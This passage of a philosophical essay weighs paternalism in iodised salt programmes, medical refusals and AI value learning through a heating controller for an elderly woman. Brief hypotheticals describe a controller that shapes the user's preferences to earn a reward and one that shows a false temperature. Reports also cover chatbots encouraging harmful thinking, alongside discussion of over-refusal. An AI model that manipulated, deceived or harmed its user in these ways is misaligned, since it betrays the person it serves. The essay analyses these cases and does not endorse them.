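The thyroid gland uses iodine to make hormones that control growth and brain development. An adult needs about 150 micrograms a day. People who get too little may develop a goitre, a swelling of the thyroid in the neck. A severe shortage in pregnancy can permanently damage the child's brain. Nobody is known to crave iodine when they run short. In some regions, soil and water contain so little of it that a whole town can be deficient without realising it.

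Salt is a convenient way to supply iodine because nearly everyone eats it. The amounts that the World Health Organization recommends fit a simple formula:

$$c = \frac{1.3 \times 150}{s}$$

Here $c$ is the number of micrograms of iodine to add to each gram of salt, $s$ is how many grams of salt people eat a day, and the factor of 1.3 allows for iodine lost before the salt reaches the table. If people eat 5 grams a day, producers should add 39 micrograms to each gram. Someone in the same country who eats 10 grams will get about 300 micrograms of iodine, which is harmless for most people, but someone who eats only 2 grams will get about 60. The programme therefore depends on people eating more salt than they need. If health campaigns persuade them to eat less, producers can add more iodine to each gram.

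Nearly nine in ten people worldwide now use iodised salt. Between 2003 and 2020, the number of countries where people get enough iodine rose from 67 to 118.

Some of the earliest evidence that iodine prevents enlarged thyroids came from schoolgirls in Akron, Ohio, whom David Marine and Oliver Kimball studied from 1917. Of the 2,190 girls who took iodine, 5 developed an enlarged thyroid, compared with 495 of the 2,305 who did not. The girls were not randomly assigned, but that cannot easily explain a difference between 0.2% and 21%. Iodine was voluntary, and only about half the girls took it. If salt producers had waited for each family to agree, many children would probably have gone without.

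James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) estimated how iodised salt, which went on sale in the United States in 1924, affected intelligence there. They compared army recruits born before and after then in places with more or less natural iodine. In the most deficient quarter of the population, iodised salt seems to have raised IQ by about 15 points. This estimate is indirect because they had no individual test scores and inferred ability from whether the army had assigned men to the air force.

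The most serious objection to iodised salt is that deaths from thyroid disease rose sharply after 1924, mostly among older people in deficient areas. A thyroid that has adapted to a shortage of iodine can become dangerously overactive when the supply suddenly increases. Those people had not agreed to take a risk that mainly benefited children not yet born. A government starting a programme now could reduce this risk by beginning with a lower dose and telling doctors what to watch for, but it could not remove it completely.

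Other objections are about freedom. In 2000, the Indian government lifted its ban on selling non-iodised salt for people to eat, arguing that such matters should be left to informed choice. The share of households with adequately iodised salt fell from about half in the late 1990s to around 30% in surveys a few years later, and by 2006 the government had restored the ban. Plain salt is cheaper to produce, so sellers may have stocked more of it, and many buyers may not have known the difference, so the fall doesn't show that informed families rejected iodine.

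### Griffin's scholars and Minogue's warning

Griffin's scholars, who would rather extend their library than buy exercise equipment, are an easier case than a hunger striker because nobody will die of their choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics worry that to treat everyone alike, a government distributing goods by need must appoint someone to decide what each person needs. That official can see that the scholars need exercise, but their desire for books depends on aims that other people don't share. Griffin thought the scholars should weigh their own health against everything else that makes their lives go well.

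In 1963, the political theorist Kenneth Minogue warned more broadly that appeals to need can justify expanding government indefinitely at the expense of individual freedom. Iodised salt lends his warning some support, since many governments now also require millers to add folic acid to flour to prevent spinal defects in babies, and other nutrients could follow. Each addition may be sensible, but the argument from need sets no limit on how many can be made.

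Defenders of needs can reply that needs have only weak priority, so officials should weigh the harm each measure prevents against what it costs and how much it interferes with people's lives. Iodised salt does well by that standard, because it prevents brain damage and hardly anyone can taste the difference, while a duty to make everyone exercise would do badly. Minogue could answer that officials would be making the comparison, and Choli's case suggests he would be right to worry.

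### Including people in the decision

Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough want people in need to help decide what they need and how to meet it. This answers Griffin's objection well, since the scholars would get their library, although the majority may outvote a scholar with a weak heart who needs something for their health instead.

Participation is also useful in prisons, because a blood test can't reveal why someone has stopped eating. Timpson (2025), the prisons minister, writes in the letter *Palestine Action Protestors* that British prisons have hundreds of cases of food refusal each year and that staff must make every effort to find out the reason and address it. In Texas, the judge could at least have met Choli and let him have a lawyer. But a fair hearing would not have been enough if the judge had listened carefully and then ordered the feeding anyway, because a striker needs the right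 to refuse.

The value of participation is less clear for a patient with anorexia. She can help choose her meals, hospital and therapist, which may make treatment easier to bear. But if she wants no treatment, the doctors still have to decide whether to accept her refusal.

Asking each person whether they want iodine would take away most of the advantage of putting it in salt. Citizens can instead vote for a government that supports the programme or object during a public consultation. Unborn children have the most to gain from the iodine, but they cannot vote or object.

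### Intervening only in uninformed or incompetent choices

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice is not really voluntary, from hard paternalism, which allows it even when the person is competent and well informed. John Stuart Mill gave an example of the soft kind. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, Mill would generally let him.

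A soft paternalist would leave the scholars alone and let doctors ask a striker whether they had been pressured or had misunderstood anything. If the striker's reasons held up, force-feeding would be hard paternalism, or something worse if the real aim was to keep order. Because starvation can damage the mind, officials could still justify force-feeding on soft paternalist grounds by waiting until a striker became confused and then claiming that the striker was no longer competent to refuse. Honouring refusals made in advance prevents this.

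Soft paternalism permits doctors to feed a patient with anorexia if the illness has taken away her ability to decide. The two sides disagree about whether it has, so the principle depends on how good the test of capacity is. If assessors fail everyone who ranks thinness above life, they are practising hard paternalism, even if they call it soft. A patient who has been through treatment several times and calmly refuses another attempt is much more like a hunger striker than one who is refusing for the first time.

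Iodised salt fits soft paternalism fairly well, since most people who buy plain salt are probably not making an informed choice to go without iodine. A government can also keep some clearly labelled plain salt on sale for anyone who has read about iodine and doesn't want it added, or whose doctor has told them to avoid it. Most shoppers will buy the iodised salt, and their children will be protected. A pregnant woman could still choose plain salt, and if she got no iodine from other food, her child would bear most of the harm. A government that wanted to stop her would have to argue from the child's needs, because her own good would not justify stopping her.

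## Proposals to build bodily needs into AI systems

Some researchers want AI systems that run someone's heating or plan their meals to use knowledge about bodies or human evolution as well as learned preferences. Unlike a government that adds iodine to salt, which makes one decision for millions of people, such a system makes many small decisions for one person and can take that person's wishes into account each time.

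Developers currently rely mainly on human preferences for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, an algorithm estimates a score that would explain their choices, and developers train the system to earn a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a similar score from what people do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods for treating preferences as universal and unchanging.

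### Why behaviour alone is not enough

An 81-year-old woman who lives alone might prefer a warm bedroom but set the heating to 14°C every night because she wrongly believes that warming the room costs twice as much as it does. A heating controller that learned from her behaviour would infer that she likes a cold room.

Algorithms usually allow for some mistakes. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a common assumption is that people choose better options more often:

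$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the probability that someone makes choice $c$, $U(c)$ is how much they can expect to value the result, and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose well. If $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random. The assumption works when mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If Ruth misjudges the bill the same way every night, a thousand more nights of data would only make the controller more confident in the wrong answer.

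Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is much more general. They split a person's behaviour into two parts:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

Here $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, $R$ is how much they value each possible action in each situation, and $p$ is how they get from what they value to what they do, including all their biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, there is some $p$ that connects the two. Ruth's behaviour fits all of these explanations:

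| What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A cold bedroom | She picks what she likes best |
| A warm bedroom | She picks what she likes least |
| Nothing in particular | She picks 14°C whatever she wants |
| A warm bedroom she can afford | She picks sensibly but is wrong about the bill |

Watching her for longer would not settle what she prefers, because the proof assumes a machine that can already predict everything she will do. Asking her may not settle it either. Her answer is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people assess their own values differently depending on details as trivial as the order of the questions.

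When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The absurd explanations are very short because they need little more than a description of what Ruth does. A realistic explanation also has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both what Ruth wants and how she chooses barely changes the length of an explanation, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether she loves or hates warmth.

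Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning works well in practice on many clearly defined problems. People also guess each other's wishes all the time, so the two researchers conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think machines need them too.

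### Whether biology can supply the missing assumption

Biology seems a promising source of such assumptions. If we assume that people generally want to stay alive, we can dismiss the idea that Ruth always picks what she likes least, since she also eats, drinks and keeps her hand out of the fire. This could be useful to a machine without common sense. But the assumption that people want to stay alive is about psychology, like the one we made about Tom, the dehydrated man.

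The assumption also doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistaken belief. A woman who keeps her home at 14°C overnight may like cold rooms, or she may be wrong about her heating bill. In either case she wants to stay alive, and with enough blankets she can expect to survive the night. Biology therefore can't distinguish between these plausible explanations, and mainly rules out ones that hardly anyone would have believed.

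Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider a more ambitious use of evolution. Some behaviour that looks irrational today might have been a sensible use of limited brainpower in the conditions our ancestors faced. Identifying such behaviour would help separate people's goals from their errors. They think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

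Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful about a version that leaves out evolution. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. Decisions made after longer thought would then count for more. If Ruth chose 14°C after an hour with her energy bills, the controller would give her choice more weight than if she had turned the dial on her way to bed. This seems more useful than physiology for deciding whether she has made a mistake. However, thinking for longer won't help her if the tariff she is reading is out of date.

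Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that people choose on the basis of feelings, which depend on signals from their organs, and that an AI system should model both. Modeling the signals alone is not enough, because a person may attribute a racing heart to attraction or to exercise, depending on what they believe.

They therefore begin with an animal whose beliefs matter much less, the roundworm *C. elegans*. Some of its sensory neurons seem to respond to relative changes in the concentration of an attractive substance:

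$$r = \frac{d}{dt}\log\gamma$$

$\gamma$ is the concentration at the worm's location, and $r$ is the signal. A rise from 10 to 11 units in a second produces the same signal as a rise from 100 to 110. If the worm keeps turning in the direction that makes the signal strongest, it will tend to move towards the source. According to Sennesh and Ramstead, the worm does not learn to link events that happen at different times, so its movements reflect what it senses now rather than what it expects. A researcher can therefore hope to infer what attracts it without first working out what it believes.

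Ruth's choice of temperature depends on what she expects from the weather, her health and the electricity company. Sennesh and Ramstead accept that a model of people would need to include learning over time and much else. So far their proposal is a hypothesis with some support from research on worms. The sleep experiments also give reason not to trust bodily signals too quickly, because volunteers' brain waves did not show how badly they were doing.

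### Whether the body has values of its own

A more radical view is that bodies have values too. The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities within limits, mostly without our noticing. It has goals in the same limited sense as a thermostat that keeps a house at a set temperature. On this view, those limits reveal the body's preferences, and an AI system should serve both these preferences and the wishes people express.

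The idea is appealing for people who cannot express a wish, such as a patient under anaesthetic, whose body is still fighting infection and regulating its temperature. It is also appealing when following a person's wish would lead to serious injury. If a girl with anorexia and a failing heart asks an AI assistant for help skipping meals, an advocate might want the assistant to give more weight to her heart than to her request. A robot that trains with a wrestler should account for how much force her elbow can take, even if she tells it not to hold back.

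Advocates can also think of cases in which a person's choice should prevail over the body's needs. A dying patient in severe pain may have refused further treatment in advance, while his body still struggles to live. A firefighter may knowingly risk her life to save a stranger.

These judgements seem right, but the body's supposed values do not explain them. A hunger striker may be just as starved as the girl with anorexia, but is competent to refuse food.

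Regulating something is also different from valuing it, as a thermostat regulates a house's temperature without valuing warmth. We can describe all the useful facts in these examples by saying what people need. Calling those needs preferences can make it look as though an AI system has to choose between two parties who disagree, when there is only one person, who may want something harmful.

Inferring what the body needs also raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. A fever, for example, could be the body defending itself or malfunctioning. Biologists often settle such questions by working out what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but what helped them have children isn't always good for an 81-year-old.

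### Starting from mammals or from evolution

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, make a more modest proposal. They imagine an AI system that starts with a rough estimate of what people value and refines it by watching them, and they suggest basing that estimate on the values people share with other mammals. A better starting estimate would let the system learn from fewer examples and do less damage while it learns.

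They divide human values into mammalian values, human thinking, and the results of thousands of years of culture. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Similar brain structures seem to underlie these systems in all mammals.

The list could prevent mistakes that a list of nutrients would not, although it doesn't specify how warm a bedroom should be or how much vitamin C people require. Sarma and Hay describe a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious and serves it for dinner. Information about attachment might have prevented this mistake, but information about protein requirements would not have.

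They also hope that many conflicts between people's values will prove shallow. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may like spices and the second noodles, so both would be happy with Thai. This resembles the claim that people share the same needs and differ only in their satisfiers, and it has the same weakness. The migrants from Punjab who kept buying expensive wheat would not have been satisfied with any cheap food that filled them up.

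*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, would give evolution a larger role. It responds to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI systems should aim for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. This resembles the informed preference of humanity as a whole, and nobody knows how to calculate it. The post proposes defining human values through evolutionary psychology instead, because evolutionary psychologists try to explain both what people value and why.

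The post suggests that evolutionary psychology could also provide a "theory of errors", which would show when people are likely to go wrong because their surroundings differ from those in which humans evolved. A taste for sugar, for example, is dangerous when sugar is cheap and plentiful. But evolutionary success is a strange standard for judging mistakes. A couple who decide not to have children fail by that standard, yet they may be entirely right about what they want.

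The post accepts that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly count against human extinction, for example, but give little or no guidance on matters remote from our ancestors' lives, which may well include central heating.

Evolution has also given people tendencies that an AI system should not serve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) attributes selfishness and the urge to dominate to natural selection, along with thirst and the fear of pain. People also readily see outsiders as a hostile tribe, and Sarma and Hay's list includes rage. Since evolution explains both the desire to keep warm and the desire to defeat rivals, someone has to decide that an AI system should help people with the first but not the second.

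### Starting from survival

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, start from what humanity needs to exist and list five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. Survival includes finding food, having shelter and staying healthy. They argue that rejecting any of the five is self-defeating, because humanity would die out, leaving nobody to value anything.

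This may give an AI system a good reason not to endanger humanity, but it gives little reason to protect Ruth. Hou and Green say that their values apply to groups, and that individuals may die in war or have no children without violating them. Humanity would survive if Ruth froze to death, so a floor for individuals needs a different justification, such as the harm to her.

Heylighen's account of how organisms work suggests a useful way to build a floor, though the paper does not propose one. Animals have internal checks that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. These checks do not add up to a single score, because an organism has to keep many quantities within limits at once, and plenty of food does not make up for a lack of oxygen. Heylighen illustrates the danger of pursuing a single goal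 with the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he also needed to eat.

### Getting from facts to values

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that much work on AI alignment mistakenly derives values from facts. In their example, someone observes that few people tell the truth and concludes that lying is ethical. This doesn't follow, because the premise only describes what people do, and an argument for what ought to happen needs at least one premise about what ought to happen.

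Kim and colleagues criticize systems that imitate people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist abuse. A robot wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing considerate pedestrians, but they think it would have learned to push and shove on a crowded New York street.

The same objection applies to arguments from biology. Suppose we learn that a cold bedroom raises Ruth's risk of serious illness. To conclude that her controller ought to warm the room, we must also assume that it ought to protect her health, at least when she hasn't accepted the risk. Kim and colleagues would probably accept such a premise, since they list health and physical security among things that are valuable in themselves. They also favour combining ethical principles with observed facts, which a minimum standard for bodily needs could do. But they describe respect for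 autonomy as an ethical principle too, so the premise about health wouldn't necessarily settle what to do when Ruth objects.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* says it avoids this problem because it only describes what people tend to judge right. That defence is reasonable for a scientific theory, but an engineer who builds an AI system to act on the description is assuming that the system ought to act on it.

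### Three designs for Ruth's heating

A system that learns preferences can also account for bodily needs in at least three ways. It can treat them as a starting estimate of what the user wants, subtract a penalty for risk, or set a fixed limit on the probability of harm. These designs can lead to quite different conditions in Ruth's bedroom. The numbers below are invented and are not medical advice.

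With the starting estimate, the controller assumes that people of Ruth's age like 19°C at night and gives this assumption as much weight as four requests. After she has asked for 14°C on $n$ nights, it sets the room to:

$$T = \frac{4 \times 19 + 14n}{4 + n}$$

She gets 18°C on the first night and 14.5°C after 36 requests. If she keeps asking, the controller always ends up setting the temperature she requests. But it would do the same if she was wrong about the bill or no longer felt the cold, because it treats every request as evidence of what she really wants. The controller also needs a good starting estimate of preferences, and Fanger's comfort formula shows how badly physiology can predict them.

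The other two designs need an estimate of Ruth's risk. Suppose her chance of a serious cold-related illness over the winter is 6% at 14°C, 3% at 16°C and 1% at 18°C, and that the controller can choose only these temperatures. With a penalty, it picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = -s\,(T - 14) - 100\,h(T)$$

Here $s$ is how much she minds each degree above 14°C, and $h(T)$ is the probability of illness at temperature $T$. If she minds mildly ($s = 0.6$), the three temperatures score −6, −4.2 and −3.4, so the controller chooses 18°C. If she minds strongly ($s = 2$), they score −6, −7 and −9, so it chooses 14°C.

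With a fixed limit, the controller sets the temperature as close to her request as it can while keeping the probability of illness at or below, say, 4%. The result is 16°C, no matter how strongly she wants the temperature she requested.

Now suppose Ruth buys a heated blanket that halves her risk at every temperature. The table shows what each design would do.

| Situation | Starting estimate | Penalty | Fixed limit |
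|---|---|---|---|
| First request, mild wish | 18°C | 18°C | 16°C |
| First request, strong wish | 18°C | 14°C | 16°C |
| 36 requests, mild wish | 14.5°C | 18°C | 16°C |
| First request, mild wish, heated blanket | 18°C | 16°C | 14°C |

Repetition overrides the starting estimate, a strong wish outweighs the penalty, and a lower risk loosens the fixed limit. It is better to limit harm than temperature itself, because a blanket lets Ruth have the cold air she likes while her body stays warm.

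A penalty is like the weak priority that Pölzler prefers for basic needs, because a strong enough wish can outweigh the risk. But someone has to decide that a serious illness counts for 100 points, because no physiologist can measure that value. The controller also has to estimate how strong Ruth's wish is. If it mistook her mild wish for a strong one, it would lower the room from 18°C to 14°C and raise her risk from 1% to 6%.

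A fixed limit protects her from that mistake, since no error about her wishes can take the room below 16°C. This is probably the best reason to use one. However, the limit depends just as heavily on the estimate of her risk. The 6% might reflect uncertainty about whether her own risk is 2% or 10%. If a doctor established that it was 2%, the limit would allow her 14°C without a blanket.

The limit also depends on the period it covers. With a limit of 4% each winter, Ruth could face about a one-in-three chance of at least one serious illness over ten winters. To keep the total risk at 4% over the decade, a designer would have to set a much stricter limit for each winter.

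### When Ruth has a reason

None of these designs takes account of why Ruth wants a cold room. Suppose she sleeps badly in a warm one, has talked to her doctor about the risk, and would rather sleep well this winter than slightly improve her chance of surviving until the next. A fixed limit would still keep her room at 16°C. We could instead make the limit a default that she may lift once she understands the risk. Severe cold can confuse people, so it would be better for her to decide during the day than at night in a freezing bedroom. A heating controller can't judge whether she is competent to decide, so a doctor might need to be involved in doubtful cases.

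Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. In their model, a person first judges the options by several standards, then weighs these judgements against each other if possible, and finally chooses. Ruth may judge a room by how well she sleeps in it, what it costs and how it affects her health. A controller that has learned only that she ranks 14°C above 18°C can't predict what she would want if heating became cheaper. If it also had the information that she was worried about the bill, it could predict that she would turn the heating up.

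They therefore agree with the defenders of bodily needs that preferences alone are not enough, but they don't propose replacing them with biology. They describe health as partly factual and partly evaluative, so a list of safe temperatures can't fully capture it. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. In their view, a good general-purpose assistant would admit that it was unsure what the user wanted, help the user make an informed choice and respect their autonomy. It would also recognise that the user's deeper values can take priority over an immediate request.

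By that standard, a good assistant would ask Ruth why she wanted the room so cold, correct any mistake about the bill and mention the blanket. If she still wanted 14°C, it would probably do as she asked. This seems better than any of the three designs alone, but it requires someone who can answer. If Ruth were unconscious or badly confused, the system would need a default, and facts about her body would be a sensible basis for one.

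Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single score can be good enough for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade one value for another. Heating is often such a task. If Ruth is choosing between a slightly warmer room and a slightly lower bill, a simple learned preference is usually enough.

Learned preferences are less trustworthy when the system can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system can appear successful by shaping what they want. If an energy company rewarded the controller for saving money without causing complaints, the controller might lower the temperature by half a degree a week until Ruth got used to the cold. Her risk of illness would not fall just because she had stopped complaining. Bodily facts are much harder to change by persuasion, which is one of the best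 reasons to include them.

A floor can protect more than health. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, proposes a "non-negotiable floor" of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that applies whatever people prefer. A controller that displayed 14°C while heating the room to 16°C might protect Ruth's health, but it would violate this floor and take away her chance to object.

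### Advice that could harm the person who asks

A chatbot faces a similar problem when someone asks for help with something that could endanger them, such as a long fast. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two methods for making assistants follow standards. In one, people rate a system's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the other, Constitutional AI, the system criticises and revises its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions.

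These methods still require someone to decide what counts as harm. Hou and Green complain that "harmlessness" is hard to define without first saying what an AI system should protect. Heylighen asks whether drugs and junk food count as harmful, and whether a chatbot should refuse to tell people where to get them. A strict rule against bodily harm might require a refusal in both cases, although few people would want a chatbot to refuse to give directions to a burger restaurant.

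Giving users whatever they ask for can be dangerous too. Heylighen cites reports of people who became psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their unhealthy thinking. A chatbot that has learned to please its users may do the most damage to those whose judgement is already failing, and it can be hard to identify them from a few typed messages.

Refusing to answer isn't always the safer choice, however. Unlike a controller that keeps a room from getting too cold, a chatbot can't stop someone from fasting. If it ends the conversation, the person may start the fast anyway without knowing the risks of thiamine deficiency and of eating again too quickly. Explaining these risks and urging the person to see a doctor could reduce the harm without helping them fast longer.
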